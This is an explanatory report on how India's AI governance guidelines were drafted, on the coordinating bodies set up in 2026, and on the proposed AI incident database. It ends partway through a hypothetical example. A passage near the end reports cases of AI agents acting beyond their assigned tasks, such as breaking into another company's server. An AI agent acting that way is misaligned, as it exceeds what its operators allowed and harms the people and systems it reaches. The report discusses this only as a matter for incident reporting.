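# India's AI governance subcommittee: its proposals for coordinating AI policy across government

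## How the draft and the final guidelines were written

The India AI Governance Guidelines are a policy document on how Indian ministries, regulators and companies should handle artificial intelligence. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released them on 5 November 2025. They began as a draft, the "Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development", which MeitY published for public comment in January 2025. A subcommittee working under the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA), the government's chief adviser on science, wrote the draft, which focused mainly on coordination. It proposed a permanent cross-ministry committee on AI, a technical secretariat inside MeitY, a national database of AI incidents, and voluntary transparency commitments from industry. A second committee reworked the draft into the final guidelines. In April 2026 the government set up the first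 of the recommended bodies, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), as MeitY announced in *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*.

Neither the draft nor the final guidelines are law. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at MeitY, told the upper house of Parliament in December 2025 that the guidelines set out principles and create no new statutory machinery, such as independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies. His statement, published by the Press Information Bureau as *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), also includes the assurance in its title. That assurance is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' status, because a text that binds nobody cannot forbid a deployment. Any real restriction has to come from an existing statute or from a regulator acting under its own law.

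### The ministry, the adviser and the regulators

MeitY is the lead ministry for AI. It runs the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing power, collects datasets and supports startups on a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion), according to MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an answer to a question in the lower house. India's AI Safety Institute, which does research and testing, is part of the same mission. MeitY therefore both promotes AI and guides its regulation.

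Rediff (2024) described the PSA's office as the top scientific advisory body to the central government. Its role is to advise and convene. Ajay Kumar Sood was the PSA throughout the two committees' work.

Sectoral regulators each oversee one field under their own law. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) supervises banks, the Securities and Exchange Board of India regulates the securities markets, and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India regulates telephone and data networks. Some had begun work on AI before the guidelines appeared. In August 2025 the RBI published the *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025), a long study of AI in finance that proposed principles for banks and other financial firms.

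### Two committees and one consultation

The process began in 2023, when the government convened an advisory group, chaired by the PSA, to develop what IndiaAI, the mission's official website, calls an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework". The people working on it came from ministries, universities, think tanks and industry associations, including Nasscom, the Indian software industry's trade body. In April 2024 an unnamed official told Rediff to expect a dedicated regulation or a comprehensive framework after that year's general election.

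A subcommittee under the advisory group wrote the draft. Its chair, Balaraman Ravindran, heads the department of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras and was also a member of the advisory group. His research centre, CeRAI, reports in *Advisory Activities* that MeitY set up the subcommittee on 9 November 2023. But USISPF (2025), a business group, gives that date for the creation of the advisory group itself, and according to the annexure to the final guidelines, the PSA's group set up the subcommittee. Most likely, the group wanted a subcommittee and MeitY issued the order.

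MeitY published the draft on 6 January 2025 and gave the public until 27 January to comment. The ministry extended the deadline to 27 February after stakeholders asked for more time, as Nagar (2025) reported in *MeitY extends deadline for public comments*.

The number of responses to the consultation is unclear. On 19 March Prasada told the lower house that the ministry had received more than 100 suggestions (Nagar, 2025, *Public consultation on 'AI Governance Guidelines Development' completed, over 100 suggestions received*). Eight months later the annexure to MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* reported more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. Neither figure comes with an explanation of how it was counted. Officials may have first counted organisations and later counted separate comments, but nobody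 has explained the gap, so the larger number is weak evidence of how broad the consultation was.

In July 2025 MeitY formed a second committee to go through the responses and write the final text. Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who then led the IndiaAI Mission, explained the decision by the pace of change in AI, in the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). Ravindran took the chair again. The annexure names three members of the earlier subcommittee, and all three also sat on the drafting committee:

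- Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, chairman of both
- Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank
- Sharad Sharma, co-founder of iSPIRT, a think tank for the Indian software industry

Singh joined them, along with Kavita Bhatia and Abhishek Aggarwal of MeitY, Avinash Agarwal of the Department of Telecommunications and Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan of IndiaAI. The others were the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan, the policy researcher Amlan Mohanty, and Kalika Bali, whom the annexure lists as an adviser to IndiaAI and the press release lists as a researcher at Microsoft.

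None of the committee's eleven members came from a sectoral regulator, even though it went on to leave enforcement to those regulators. Ravindran did provide one link, since he had also served on the RBI's committee on AI in finance. The drafting committee took its seven guiding principles, or "sutras", from that committee's report and adapted them for use outside banking. One of them, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation before caution when other considerations are equal.

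The two committees had the same terms of reference, but their documents differ a good deal. Both were to produce a framework that would promote innovation and adoption while reducing risk, and guidelines that would help Indian firms compete. LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), a newspaper report from the day of the launch, described the final text as a "significantly changed revision". According to the report, the subcommittee had stressed reducing risk, while the drafting committee stressed innovation with guardrails and dropped much of the earlier material from NITI Aayog and the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD). The drafting committee did, however, use the OECD's definition of an AI incident. Ravindran explained the change of emphasis by saying that the committee had chosen the word "guidelines" over "regulation"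 because "we don't want it to be viewed as something that throttles AI adoption".

### What the subcommittee thought was wrong

The draft is based on the criticism that Indian government departments and regulators examine AI one field at a time. In the words of a law firm's summary on Mondaq, they work "in silos", which wastes effort and leaves nobody in charge of risks that cross sectors.

Suppose that one language model runs a bank's loan assistant, an insurer's claims desk and a hospital's appointment line, and that it works less well for speakers of one language than for other users. The RBI might record a small fault in lending and the insurance regulator a small fault in claims, but no office would be responsible for noticing that the faults share a cause.

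The subcommittee analysed AI systems through development, deployment and what it called diffusion, the long-run effect of wide use. It also considered together everyone involved: the people whose data goes into a system, those who supply the data, the developers, the deployers and the end users. A regulator with powers over one kind of firm sees only part of that chain. The subcommittee found no dependable way to trace data, models and actors along the whole chain, and so no dependable way to assign responsibility when something goes wrong. It had similar concerns about particular laws. Indian law already punishes harmful deepfakes, for instance, but the means of detecting and preventing them were weak.

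The subcommittee favoured a "techno-legal" approach, which means building legal requirements into software so that the software helps enforce them. Giving the various actors digital identities, for example, could let an investigator reconstruct who did what. The subcommittee wanted such tools reviewed periodically to check that they stayed accurate and respected free speech and privacy.

Government officials have since accepted the broad diagnosis. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a February explainer from the Press Information Bureau, still describes responsibility for AI as spread over several agencies and says that a permanent mechanism between them could help.

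Some commenters raised the more basic question of what the new arrangements would coordinate. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, otherwise welcomed the draft but noted that the subcommittee had deliberately left AI undefined. The Internet Governance Project (2025), an academic group, objected to the term itself. It preferred "advanced machine learning" and pointed out that applications such as spam filters and translation have been around for 30 years. The objection matters in practice because, if there is no clear line between AI and ordinary software, an AI committee's remit is either very wide or arbitrary, and regulators already supervise much of what it would cover. But a fixed definition quickly becomes outdated, which was the government's stated reason for keeping it adaptable. The drafting committee settled on a broad definition of AI as a machine-based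 system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This gives officials a common vocabulary but does little to narrow what counts as AI.

### The six recommendations

The subcommittee turned its diagnosis into six proposals:

1. Set up an Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee, or Governance Group, to bring the relevant authorities together.
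2. House a Technical Secretariat in MeitY to give that committee expert support.
3. Build a database of AI incidents, to learn which risks actually occur in India.
4. Seek voluntary commitments on transparency from the companies that develop and deploy AI.
5. Examine technical measures against AI risks, such as watermarks and labels on generated content.
6. Put measures on AI into the proposed Digital India Act, including better handling of complaints and disputes.

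This report follows the first four, which depend on one another because the secretariat was to serve the committee, run the database and negotiate the commitments. The last two belong more to the law on online content and platforms, where the government has moved faster and made binding rules. In February 2026 it amended the IT Rules to require online platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours after a court or competent authority flags it.

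### No separate AI law, for the time being

The drafting committee decided that India did not need a separate law on AI "at this stage", given its assessment of the risks. It wanted the state to govern the uses of AI, not the underlying technology. It reasoned that existing statutes already cover many of the harms. For example, the Information Technology Act and the criminal code apply to a deepfake that impersonates someone, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act applies to a developer who trains a model on personal data without consent.

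That last example is less reassuring than it looks, because the data protection law was not yet in force when the committee wrote. Parliament had passed it more than two years earlier, but the government had not issued the rules to implement it. The committee also listed open questions about how the law treats personal data that is already public, which makes up much of developers' training data.

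The drafting committee also called for an urgent review to find gaps in existing law and for targeted amendments to fill them. The Information Technology Act dates from 2000, and its definition of an "intermediary" covers telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes. Intermediaries have "safe harbour", or immunity for what other people post, so long as they do not select or modify the material. A system that writes its own answers does not fit these terms well. The subcommittee had already observed that AI providers cannot count on safe harbour by default, according to a *Hindustan Times* report that SFIT Library (2025) reposted, but it made no recommendation on the point. The drafting committee asked for an amendment to settle how the Act classifies AI systems and who is liable for them.

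Sectoral regulators remain responsible for enforcement. In finance, for example, the finance ministry and the RBI would apply the framework. The committee advised regulators to concentrate on real and present harm, and to avoid licences and compulsory approvals unless they judged them necessary. It also expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matured, with regulators enforcing those too.

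India has no single regulator for emerging technologies, and the committee did not propose one. MeitY is the "nodal", or lead, ministry, but it has no authority to enforce banking or insurance law. The committee instead proposed a "whole-of-government" approach, in which ministries, regulators and standards bodies make and apply AI policy together. Its reasons included the lack of a single regulator, the breadth of AI and the limited capacity of existing regulators. With no AI statute or AI regulator, a risk that falls between two sectors gets attention only if a coordinating body notices it and persuades someone with legal powers to act.

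The government kept to its decision against a law for about eight months. In December 2025 Prasada repeated that India did not need one yet. On 3 July 2026 S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said that existing provisions had been adequate so far but "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", as The Pioneer reported in *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He also said that month that his officials could prepare draft legislation, but that he could not comment on when it would come out. His minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had suggested in June that a new legal framework might be necessary. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). On 23 October he said that the risks of AI now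 warranted a law, and spoke of a consultation in the coming weeks, as EconoTimes reported in *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

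## The coordinating committee and its technical secretariat

India needs a body to coordinate its ministries and regulators, with or without an AI law. The subcommittee wanted MeitY and the PSA to establish the coordination committee as an "empowered mechanism". The Technical Secretariat would do the committee's research and staff work.

### What the subcommittee proposed

The subcommittee wanted the coordinating committee to include both officials and outsiders. Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues quoted the relevant passages of the draft in *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'*, a submission from an Indian law school and the Swiss consultancy RegHorizon. The PSA might head the committee. Official members could come from MeitY, NITI Aayog, two standards bodies, other central departments and sectoral regulators such as the RBI. Non-official members could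 include representatives of AI developers, deployers, data suppliers, the people the data describes, and end users.

Storyboard18, an Indian news site, listed the committee's main tasks:

- harmonise what the various authorities were already doing, and issue joint guidance
- strengthen existing laws and promote self-regulation
- gain enough sight of AI systems to assess their risks, especially systems from private companies that deal with no regulator at present
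- encourage the creation of Indian and sector-specific datasets for testing whether models are fair

Getting information about private systems was probably the hardest of these. A bank has to answer the RBI's questions about its software, but a company selling a general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent sectoral regulator. The "empowered" committee would have had no authority beyond its members' seniority, and would have depended on such companies' goodwill, because the subcommittee advised against making either body a statutory authority for the time being. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, the subcommittee thought that decision needed much more analysis of gaps, requirements and unintended outcomes.

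The Technical Secretariat would have more practical duties than the coordinating committee. A law firm's commentary, *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (Rishikaa and Singh, 2025), described it as a technical advisory body that would map India's AI ecosystem, monitor developments, identify regulatory gaps and training needs, and work with industry on new governance tools. It would also develop metrics and protocols for accountability, run the incident database and seek transparency pledges from industry.

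MeitY would staff the secretariat with its own officials, lateral hires (people recruited from outside the civil service), young professionals and consultants. Departments and regulators on the committee would lend officers, and experts would come from universities and companies. USISPF considered this recruitment necessary because MeitY lacked the capacity for the job. The loaned officers might have mattered most, because someone from the RBI who spent two years working beside someone from the insurance regulator would be well placed to notice a fault common to both sectors.

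Commenters mostly liked the committee. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, preferred it to a fragmented approach and thought a body including regulators such as the RBI and the telecom regulator would be a good start. Dadhich and colleagues agreed that lessons from one sector could help another, but feared the government might turn away from sector-specific work too early. They also suggested inviting states with a good record in AI.

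The Centre for Internet & Society doubted that coordination inside government would be enough. A credit-scoring system and a system for diagnosing disease may both make predictions, but they cause different kinds of harm and need different tests. Rishikaa and Singh objected that the subcommittee had not explained how the committee and the secretariat would work together or avoid overlapping with existing bodies.

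### How the drafting committee divided the work

The drafting committee kept the coordination committee but renamed it the AI Governance Group (AIGG). The AIGG would still be permanent, with the PSA as its chair. The drafting committee moved outside experts to a separate advisory panel, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC), and gave most of the technical work to the AI Safety Institute (AISI). It dropped the Technical Secretariat as a separate body.

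In the final guidelines, which MeitY published, the committee called the AIGG "a small and effective decision-making body". Its suggested membership was hardly small. It named 14 institutions, seven of them regulators or similar bodies, and left room for more. The committee did label the list illustrative. It gave the AIGG five main functions:

- coordinate policy across ministries, departments and regulators, and oversee issues that cross sectors
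- review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines to hold firms to local law
- oversee national initiatives on AI governance
- promote responsible innovation and useful deployment in key sectors
- study emerging risks, regulatory gaps and the need for legal amendments

MeitY would appoint the TPEC, a small group with experience in fields such as frontier research, engineering, law, public administration and national security. It would brief the AIGG on new AI capabilities, risks, policy in other countries and India's AI diplomacy. Outsiders would have a smaller role than under the draft, which would have allowed someone representing end users to join the main committee. TPEC members would only advise that committee, and their fields were chosen for expertise rather than to represent affected groups.

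The AISI's duties covered much of what the subcommittee had wanted from the secretariat. It would test AI systems, draft standards and evaluation methods, train officials, and study AI's likely effects on areas such as labour and competition. It would also represent India in the international network of AI safety institutes, and give the AIGG and TPEC risk assessments and updates on industry compliance. The committee proposed a hub-and-spoke model, with a "dedicated secretariat" for research, drafting and capacity building. But that secretariat would serve the institute, and the committee did not mention regulators lending officers to it.

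The drafting committee did not explain these changes in its chapter on institutions, its action plan or its account of its own work. The most likely explanation for dropping the Technical Secretariat is that the AISI, which the committee described as "recently established", already had a place for technical staff. The outsiders' loss of their seats is harder to explain, but officials may have wanted to discuss security and unfinished policy without companies present.

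Dadhich and colleagues had worried about the future of sector-specific work. The new arrangement addressed this criticism by giving sectoral regulators the lead in monitoring harm, issuing guidance and enforcing the rules in their own fields. The committee did less to prevent overlap between the AIGG, the TPEC and the AISI, which would all look for emerging risks and gaps in regulation. Perhaps the AISI would do the analysis, the TPEC would turn it into advice and the AIGG would decide, but the committee did not set out that sequence or say what should happen if the two advisory bodies disagreed.

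### The bodies of April 2026

On 13 April 2026 MeitY issued two office memoranda, which are administrative orders rather than legislation. The first, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), set up a ten-member group. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called it India's first formal top-level inter-ministerial body for coordinating AI policy. The minister for electronics and IT, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs the group. Jitin Prasada is vice-chair, and MeitY's secretary, its most senior civil servant, is the convener.

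The table compares the membership with the two earlier proposals.

| | Coordination committee (draft) | AIGG (final guidelines) | AIGEG (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chair** | PSA, as a suggestion | PSA | Minister for electronics and IT |
| **Ministries and departments** | MeitY and other central departments | MeitY, home affairs, external affairs, science and technology, telecommunications | MeitY (three seats), telecommunications, economic affairs, science and technology |
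| **Regulators and similar bodies** | RBI; securities, insurance and telecom regulators; medical research council; others | RBI; securities, telecom and competition regulators; Data Protection Board; medical research council; University Grants Commission; others | None |
| **Standards bodies** | Bureau of Indian Standards, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | None listed | None |
| **Advisers and security officials** | NITI Aayog | NITI Aayog, Office of the PSA | PSA, chief economic adviser, head of NITI Aayog, National Security Council Secretariat |
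| **Outside members** | Representatives of developers, deployers, data providers, people whose data is used, and end users | None; experts sit on the TPEC | None; experts sit on the TPEC |

The AIGEG is much closer to the "small" body the drafting committee described, but it became small by leaving out every regulator. This is a serious loss, since the final guidelines rely on regulators for enforcement. The RBI and the insurance regulator can still share what they know by letter or when invited to a meeting, but they have no permanent seat from which to raise problems. The finance ministry's economic affairs department is a member, but it does not supervise banks.

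The home and foreign ministries are missing too. A representative of the National Security Council Secretariat may cover some of the home ministry's concerns. The foreign ministry has no obvious substitute, even though the group must develop India's position on AI governance and the final guidelines make that ministry responsible for AI diplomacy. None of the three lists includes the states, which run India's police forces and most of its public hospitals.

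The PSA can advise ministries, but a cabinet minister as chair can take a dispute to his colleagues and commit his own department's money and staff to a decision. Vaishnaw also runs the railways and the information and broadcasting ministry, so he has direct authority over a wide area of public AI use. The drawback is that MeitY has an AI industry to promote, which the PSA did not, and it now holds the posts of chair, vice-chair and convener in a group that is supposed to balance the ministry's views against those of other departments.

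#### Work on jobs

The AIGEG's terms of reference list nine tasks. Six come almost word for word from the final guidelines, and the other three concern employment, which explains the word "Economic" in the name. Vikaspedia, a government information portal, traces the employment tasks to the Economic Survey, the government's annual review of the economy, which called for an authority to align the use of AI with labour market realities and social stability.

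The group must first work with industry and others on a ten-year roadmap for deploying AI. For the roadmap, it must estimate which kinds of job AI will affect, where in the country the effects will be concentrated, and how far AI will replace or assist workers. It must then sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", based on the availability of data and skills, the state of the law, and whether the labour market can adjust. Finally, it must assess the effects on employment in advance and prepare transition plans that allow for informal work and for differences in skill and region.

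The sorting exercise could be useful. A tool that helps a rural clinic read X-rays might go under "deploy" if the clinic has no radiologist to displace, while a system that replaces thousands of call-centre workers in one city might go under "defer". But the memorandum attaches no consequences to the labels, so a private employer could ignore a "defer", even if a government department might respect one when buying software. The group also has no member from the labour or education ministries, which would have to carry out much of any transition plan.

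#### The expert panel

The second memorandum, MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), set up a panel of six. MeitY's secretary chairs it. The two academic members are Balaraman Ravindran, who had led both drafting committees, and Rajat Moona, director of IIT Gandhinagar. The other three members represent the industry associations Nasscom, the Data Security Council of India, and MAIT, which represents hardware manufacturers.

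According to MeitY's description, reported in News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026), the AIGEG sets strategy and coordinates policy, and the TPEC turns technical and policy questions into advice the AIGEG can act on. The TPEC is narrower than the panel the drafting committee had in mind. The secretary has experience of public administration, but the listed members include no specialist in law or national security. The industry representatives might bring such specialists with them, though they would still be speaking for their associations.

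### Whether the AIGEG has met

There is little sign of activity so far. When MeitY announced the TPEC, Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* noted that the panel's first meetings and priorities were still to come. No report of an AIGEG meeting or decision had surfaced by early December 2026. The group may have met without telling the press, but outsiders have no way to judge its work.

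The closest thing to a programme comes from unnamed officials. Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reported that they expected the group to push for a common legal framework for AI companies and to direct most funding to a few uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education, with measurable results in 12 to 18 months. They also expected it to prioritise retraining and consult on which jobs were at risk. The officials made these forecasts about two weeks after the memorandum. Even if the 12 to 18 months began then, the first results would not be due until spring 2027.

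The government's largest change of direction since April has been its move towards an AI law. One of the AIGEG's tasks is to study the need for legal change, and its chair, Vaishnaw, made the October announcements. He may have consulted the group first, but any role it had in the decision is not public. By 6 December the promised consultation paper was late, and MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

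### Coordination without command

Eleven days after the AIGEG was created, a retired senior civil servant criticised it in an opinion article for ThePrint, *India's AI group is a coordination committee* (2026). He argued that the group cannot make a reluctant ministry change its training programmes, overrule a purchase that would destroy jobs, or set binding deadlines. In his words, "Coordination without coercive authority produces reports, not results." He wanted a Supreme AI Council under the Prime Minister with power to settle disputes between ministries. The AIGEG would sit beneath it and carry out and monitor its decisions. Defence, education, industry and academia would have permanent seats on both bodies.

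Some of his details are questionable. He described the convener as a joint secretary-level official, but the memorandum gives the job to MeitY's secretary, who ranks higher. Industry and academia do have permanent places on the TPEC, but it is an advisory panel, and these places are a poor substitute for seats on the body that makes the decisions.

The text of the memorandum supports his main point. It lets the group "coordinate", "oversee", "review" and "issue guidelines", but it does not require any ministry or regulator to comply. It also provides no budget, staff or timetable for meetings. The government could reply that it intended this. Prasada had already told Parliament that the guidelines create no new statutory machinery, and the drafting committee wanted regulators to keep their own powers. On that view, the AIGEG exists to build agreement, and binding obligations come from laws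 that others enforce. This design is reasonable if the people with legal powers take part, so the regulators' absence does more damage than the group's inability to give orders.

A council under the Prime Minister could settle disputes between ministries, such as MeitY and the finance ministry, which Vaishnaw cannot do alone. It would not by itself create any legal duty for companies.

The AIGEG may have more influence over funding. If it does steer funding as Aryan's officials expected, much of the money could come from the IndiaAI Mission, which Vaishnaw's ministry runs. That would give the group influence over startups and public projects that want support, but little over large companies that don't need it.

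### Capture and independence

Dadhich and colleagues were more worried about whom the Technical Secretariat would serve. They warned of "regulatory capture", in which a public body comes to favour the interests it should check. They said a secretariat under MeitY might go easier on the government's own AI projects than on private ones, or might favour large technology companies over small ones. They thought the first danger was worse because India's data protection law already gives the state wide exemptions, so government systems would face light scrutiny under both the law and the secretariat. They suggested an independent supervisory body with members from universities, civil society, industry and the legislature.

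As an advisory body, the secretariat could not license products or fine companies, which limits what anyone would gain by capturing it. But it would collect incident reports, define metrics and negotiate with industry, so anyone who influenced that work would influence which problems ministers heard about.

The government never set up the secretariat, but the concern applies equally to what replaced it. The AISI is part of MeitY's own mission. MeitY's secretary chairs the TPEC and convenes the group that the TPEC advises, so expert advice critical of the ministry has to pass through its top official.

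The Internet Governance Project asked for "appropriate checks and balances" in both the committee and the secretariat, without saying what they should be. The Centre for Internet & Society proposed protecting officials' autonomy, capping the share of industry representatives, disclosing experts' affiliations and considering members from civil society. Of these, only disclosure has clearly happened, and only because the industry seats belong to named associations. Those associations hold half the places on the TPEC, and civil society holds none. Neither memorandum requires the bodies to publish their advice, record dissent or report to Parliament.

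These omissions mattered less while the government relied on voluntary measures. It is now considering a law, and the TPEC's terms of reference include identifying gaps in regulation. Three of the committee's six members represent companies that such a law could regulate.

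## The AI incident database

The AIGEG and its expert panel can act only on problems they know about. The subcommittee therefore proposed a national database of AI incidents, so that the government could base policy on the "actual incidence" of AI risks in India. NITI Aayog had made a similar proposal in 2021. The drafting committee kept the proposed database but changed its design. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that it was running.

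### What the subcommittee wanted to collect

Indian organisations already had to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep their system logs for 180 days under a 2022 order from the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency.

The subcommittee's description of an AI incident covered much more than attacks. As quoted in *AI Governance Guidelines* (Rautray, 2025), it included any harmful result of using AI that could disadvantage people, businesses or society. Its examples included malfunctions, discriminatory results, privacy violations, physical danger and "emergent" behaviour, which a system's designers did not foresee. A chatbot that gave farmers dangerous advice about pesticides would count, even if nobody had tampered with it.

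At first, only public-sector organisations would have to report incidents, but the subcommittee would encourage private companies to do so too. The Technical Secretariat would "establish, house, and operate" the database, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*.

Reports would be confidential, and the secretariat would use them for reducing harm, "not fault finding". USISPF took this to mean that the government wanted to encourage reporting, not punish those who reported. If companies expect to be fined for every fault they report, they will report very few, and the government will learn little.

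### The design in the final guidelines

The drafting committee replaced the secretariat's single repository with a network of databases. Under MeitY's final guidelines, sectoral regulators or other authorised bodies could keep local databases, and a national database would query them and collect their records.

For this to work, every local database has to follow the same schema, meaning the same fields and categories. If the RBI files a fault under "unfair rejection" and the insurance regulator files the same fault under "model error", nobody can add the two together. With a common schema, reports of the same faulty model from a bank, an insurer and a hospital might all appear under one heading. The schema would also need a field identifying the model involved, but the committee did not specify the fields.

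Public bodies, companies, regulators and individuals could all submit reports. The committee wanted organisations to report their own incidents, under protocols that protected confidentiality and "without the threat of penalties". But it also wanted regulators to enforce existing law when an AI system broke it, and it did not say whether a company that reported a fault would still face penalties under that law. This uncertainty could make careful companies hesitate to report serious incidents.

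The committee also dropped the compulsory part of the draft. Public-sector organisations, like everyone else, would only receive encouragement to report.

Officials would use the records to learn what kinds of harm AI causes in India, and when and why it occurs. That evidence would inform an Indian system for classifying AI risks, and later reports would show whether the classification needed changing.

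The committee also wanted the database to include classified intelligence on AI-enabled disinformation, cyberattacks and "hybrid threats". Law enforcement agencies could work with the AISI and the TPEC to decide how to use incident reports to protect telecom networks, power grids and nuclear plants. This security role is hard to combine with public access. The committee asked for secure storage and communication but did not set out which records outsiders could see, and officials who have to protect some secrets may find it easiest to close the whole database.

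The committee wanted each organisation that deploys AI to run its own channel for users' complaints, in several languages and separate from the incident database. The separation makes some sense, because people who complain usually want a remedy, and the database is for collecting evidence about causes. But complaints are often the first sign of a fault, and the committee did not ask organisations to pass on the patterns they found in them.

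The action plan calls for laying the groundwork for the database in the short term and operating it in the medium term, but gives no dates for either term.

The database also has no operator, because the committee did not reassign the job once the Technical Secretariat was gone. The AISI is the obvious candidate, since it took over most of the secretariat's technical work, but running the database is not among its listed functions. The plan includes CERT-In because the committee wanted to use its existing reporting system to monitor weaknesses in AI. CERT-In has experience collecting reports, but its expertise is in security rather than in problems such as unfair lending.

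### Two definitions of an incident

The final guidelines contain two definitions of an AI incident, and they cover different events.

In the main text, the committee used the OECD's definition, under which an incident occurs when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.

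The glossary defines an incident as any malfunction, unintended result or unpredictable behaviour of an AI system that could cause harm or infringe someone's legal rights. This is looser than the OECD's definition because the harm need not have happened. If a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse catches the mistake, the event is an incident only under the glossary's definition.

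The glossary is also narrower because it covers only cases where the system doesn't work as it should. When a fraudster clones a man's voice to rob his mother, the software may be working perfectly. The OECD's definition covers harm from the "use" of AI, so it includes the fraud if she loses money. The glossary probably excludes it, although deepfake impersonation is one of the harms that worried the committee most.

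Totals from local databases that used different definitions would not be comparable. It would be better to record actual harm and near misses as separate categories. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) does roughly this by defining an "AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm, alongside an AI incident.

### Related designs

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the technical arm of the Department of Telecommunications, had already begun a schema for its own field. In June 2025, *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* (Grover, 2025) reported that the centre's draft standard would record AI failures, unexpected results and the harmful effects of automated decisions. Reportable events included telecom outages, power grid failures and security breaches. According to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting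 guidelines for critical infrastructure*, companies, developers and public institutions would report to a central database. The standard was still a draft when the drafting committee listed it that November. The draft shows what one local database might look like, but a schema built around outages would need new categories before a bank or a hospital could use it.

Raju and Ravindran's paper came out in October 2025, a month before the final guidelines. Ravindran chaired the drafting committee, whose endnotes cite the paper as awaiting publication. The two texts describe the federated database in very similar terms, so the committee probably took the structure from the paper, though it left out most of the powers the paper proposed.

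| | Draft | Raju and Ravindran | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Technical Secretariat | Independent ombudsman | None named |
| **Structure** | One repository | National database linked to local ones | National database linked to local ones |
| **Who must report** | Public-sector organisations, at first | Developers and deployers of high-risk public systems; organisations that use AI in daily operations | Nobody |
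| **Penalties** | Focus on reducing harm, not finding fault | Regulators could impose fines or have a system withdrawn | No threat of penalties for reporting |

Raju and Ravindran wanted an ombudsman because India has no equivalent of CERT-In for AI incidents. The ombudsman would set deadlines for reporting, checking and publishing incidents, and audit the database regularly. Software would also gather Indian cases from news articles, legal documents and foreign databases, so the ombudsman would not have to wait for companies to report them. The ombudsman would also keep a register of AI systems that the government uses in areas such as welfare, policing and healthcare.

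In January 2026 the PSA's office returned to the subject in a white paper on "techno-legal" governance. According to a news agency report carried by Public TV (2026), the national database would cover safety failures, biased outcomes and security breaches. Public bodies, companies, researchers and civil society organisations would submit reports. The office used the OECD's AI incident monitor as one model but wanted the Indian version to fit the country's own sectors and institutions.

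The white paper's database would also support "data-driven audits and targeted regulatory interventions", according to the blog *Tech Ticker* (2026). This would make the records more useful to regulators but make reporting riskier for companies. A bank that reports a fault in confidence and is then audited is unlikely to report the next one. Regulators could reduce the problem by acting only on patterns across many reports, or by counting a prompt report in the company's favour.

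### The duty to report that already exists

No launch of the national database is known, and IT ministry sources did not mention one when a reporter asked about incident reporting in September 2026. The reporter wanted to know whether they would tighten the system after recent cases of AI agents acting beyond their assigned tasks. According to the Press Trust of India report *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (Business Standard, 2026), the sources replied that such events count as cyber incidents, that "an obligation to report exists", and that they were already tightening the "norms, timeframe and content" of reporting.

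The reporting obligation the officials described is almost certainly CERT-In's. By Rautray's summary, CERT-In's rules cover events that compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data, allow unauthorised access, disrupt services or networks, threaten public safety, or violate security policies. An AI agent that breaks into another company's server clearly qualifies, but one that stays within its permissions and wrongly cancels a thousand people's insurance may not. The officials were right about the cases they were asked about, but India imposes no general duty to report harm from AI.

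In November CERT-In issued guidelines on auditing the security of companies' AI systems. Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026) listed continuous monitoring, classification of systems by risk, incident reporting within six hours and log retention for 180 days. The six-hour deadline and 180-day retention period are the same as in the 2022 order.

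The guidelines set four tiers of risk, and small firms and startups are not exempt from the requirements for high-risk and critical systems. But CERT-In did not specify the legal provision behind the guidelines, when they apply or what happens to organisations that ignore them, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). The older order still applies to cybersecurity incidents, whether or not the guidelines are binding.

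### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a bank updates the model that scores small-loan applications. The new version treats gaps in mobile phone payments as a sign of risk, and it rejects seasonal migrant workers who would have repaid their loans. An analyst at the bank notices the pattern after three months. Nobody has broken into the system, and no data has leaked.

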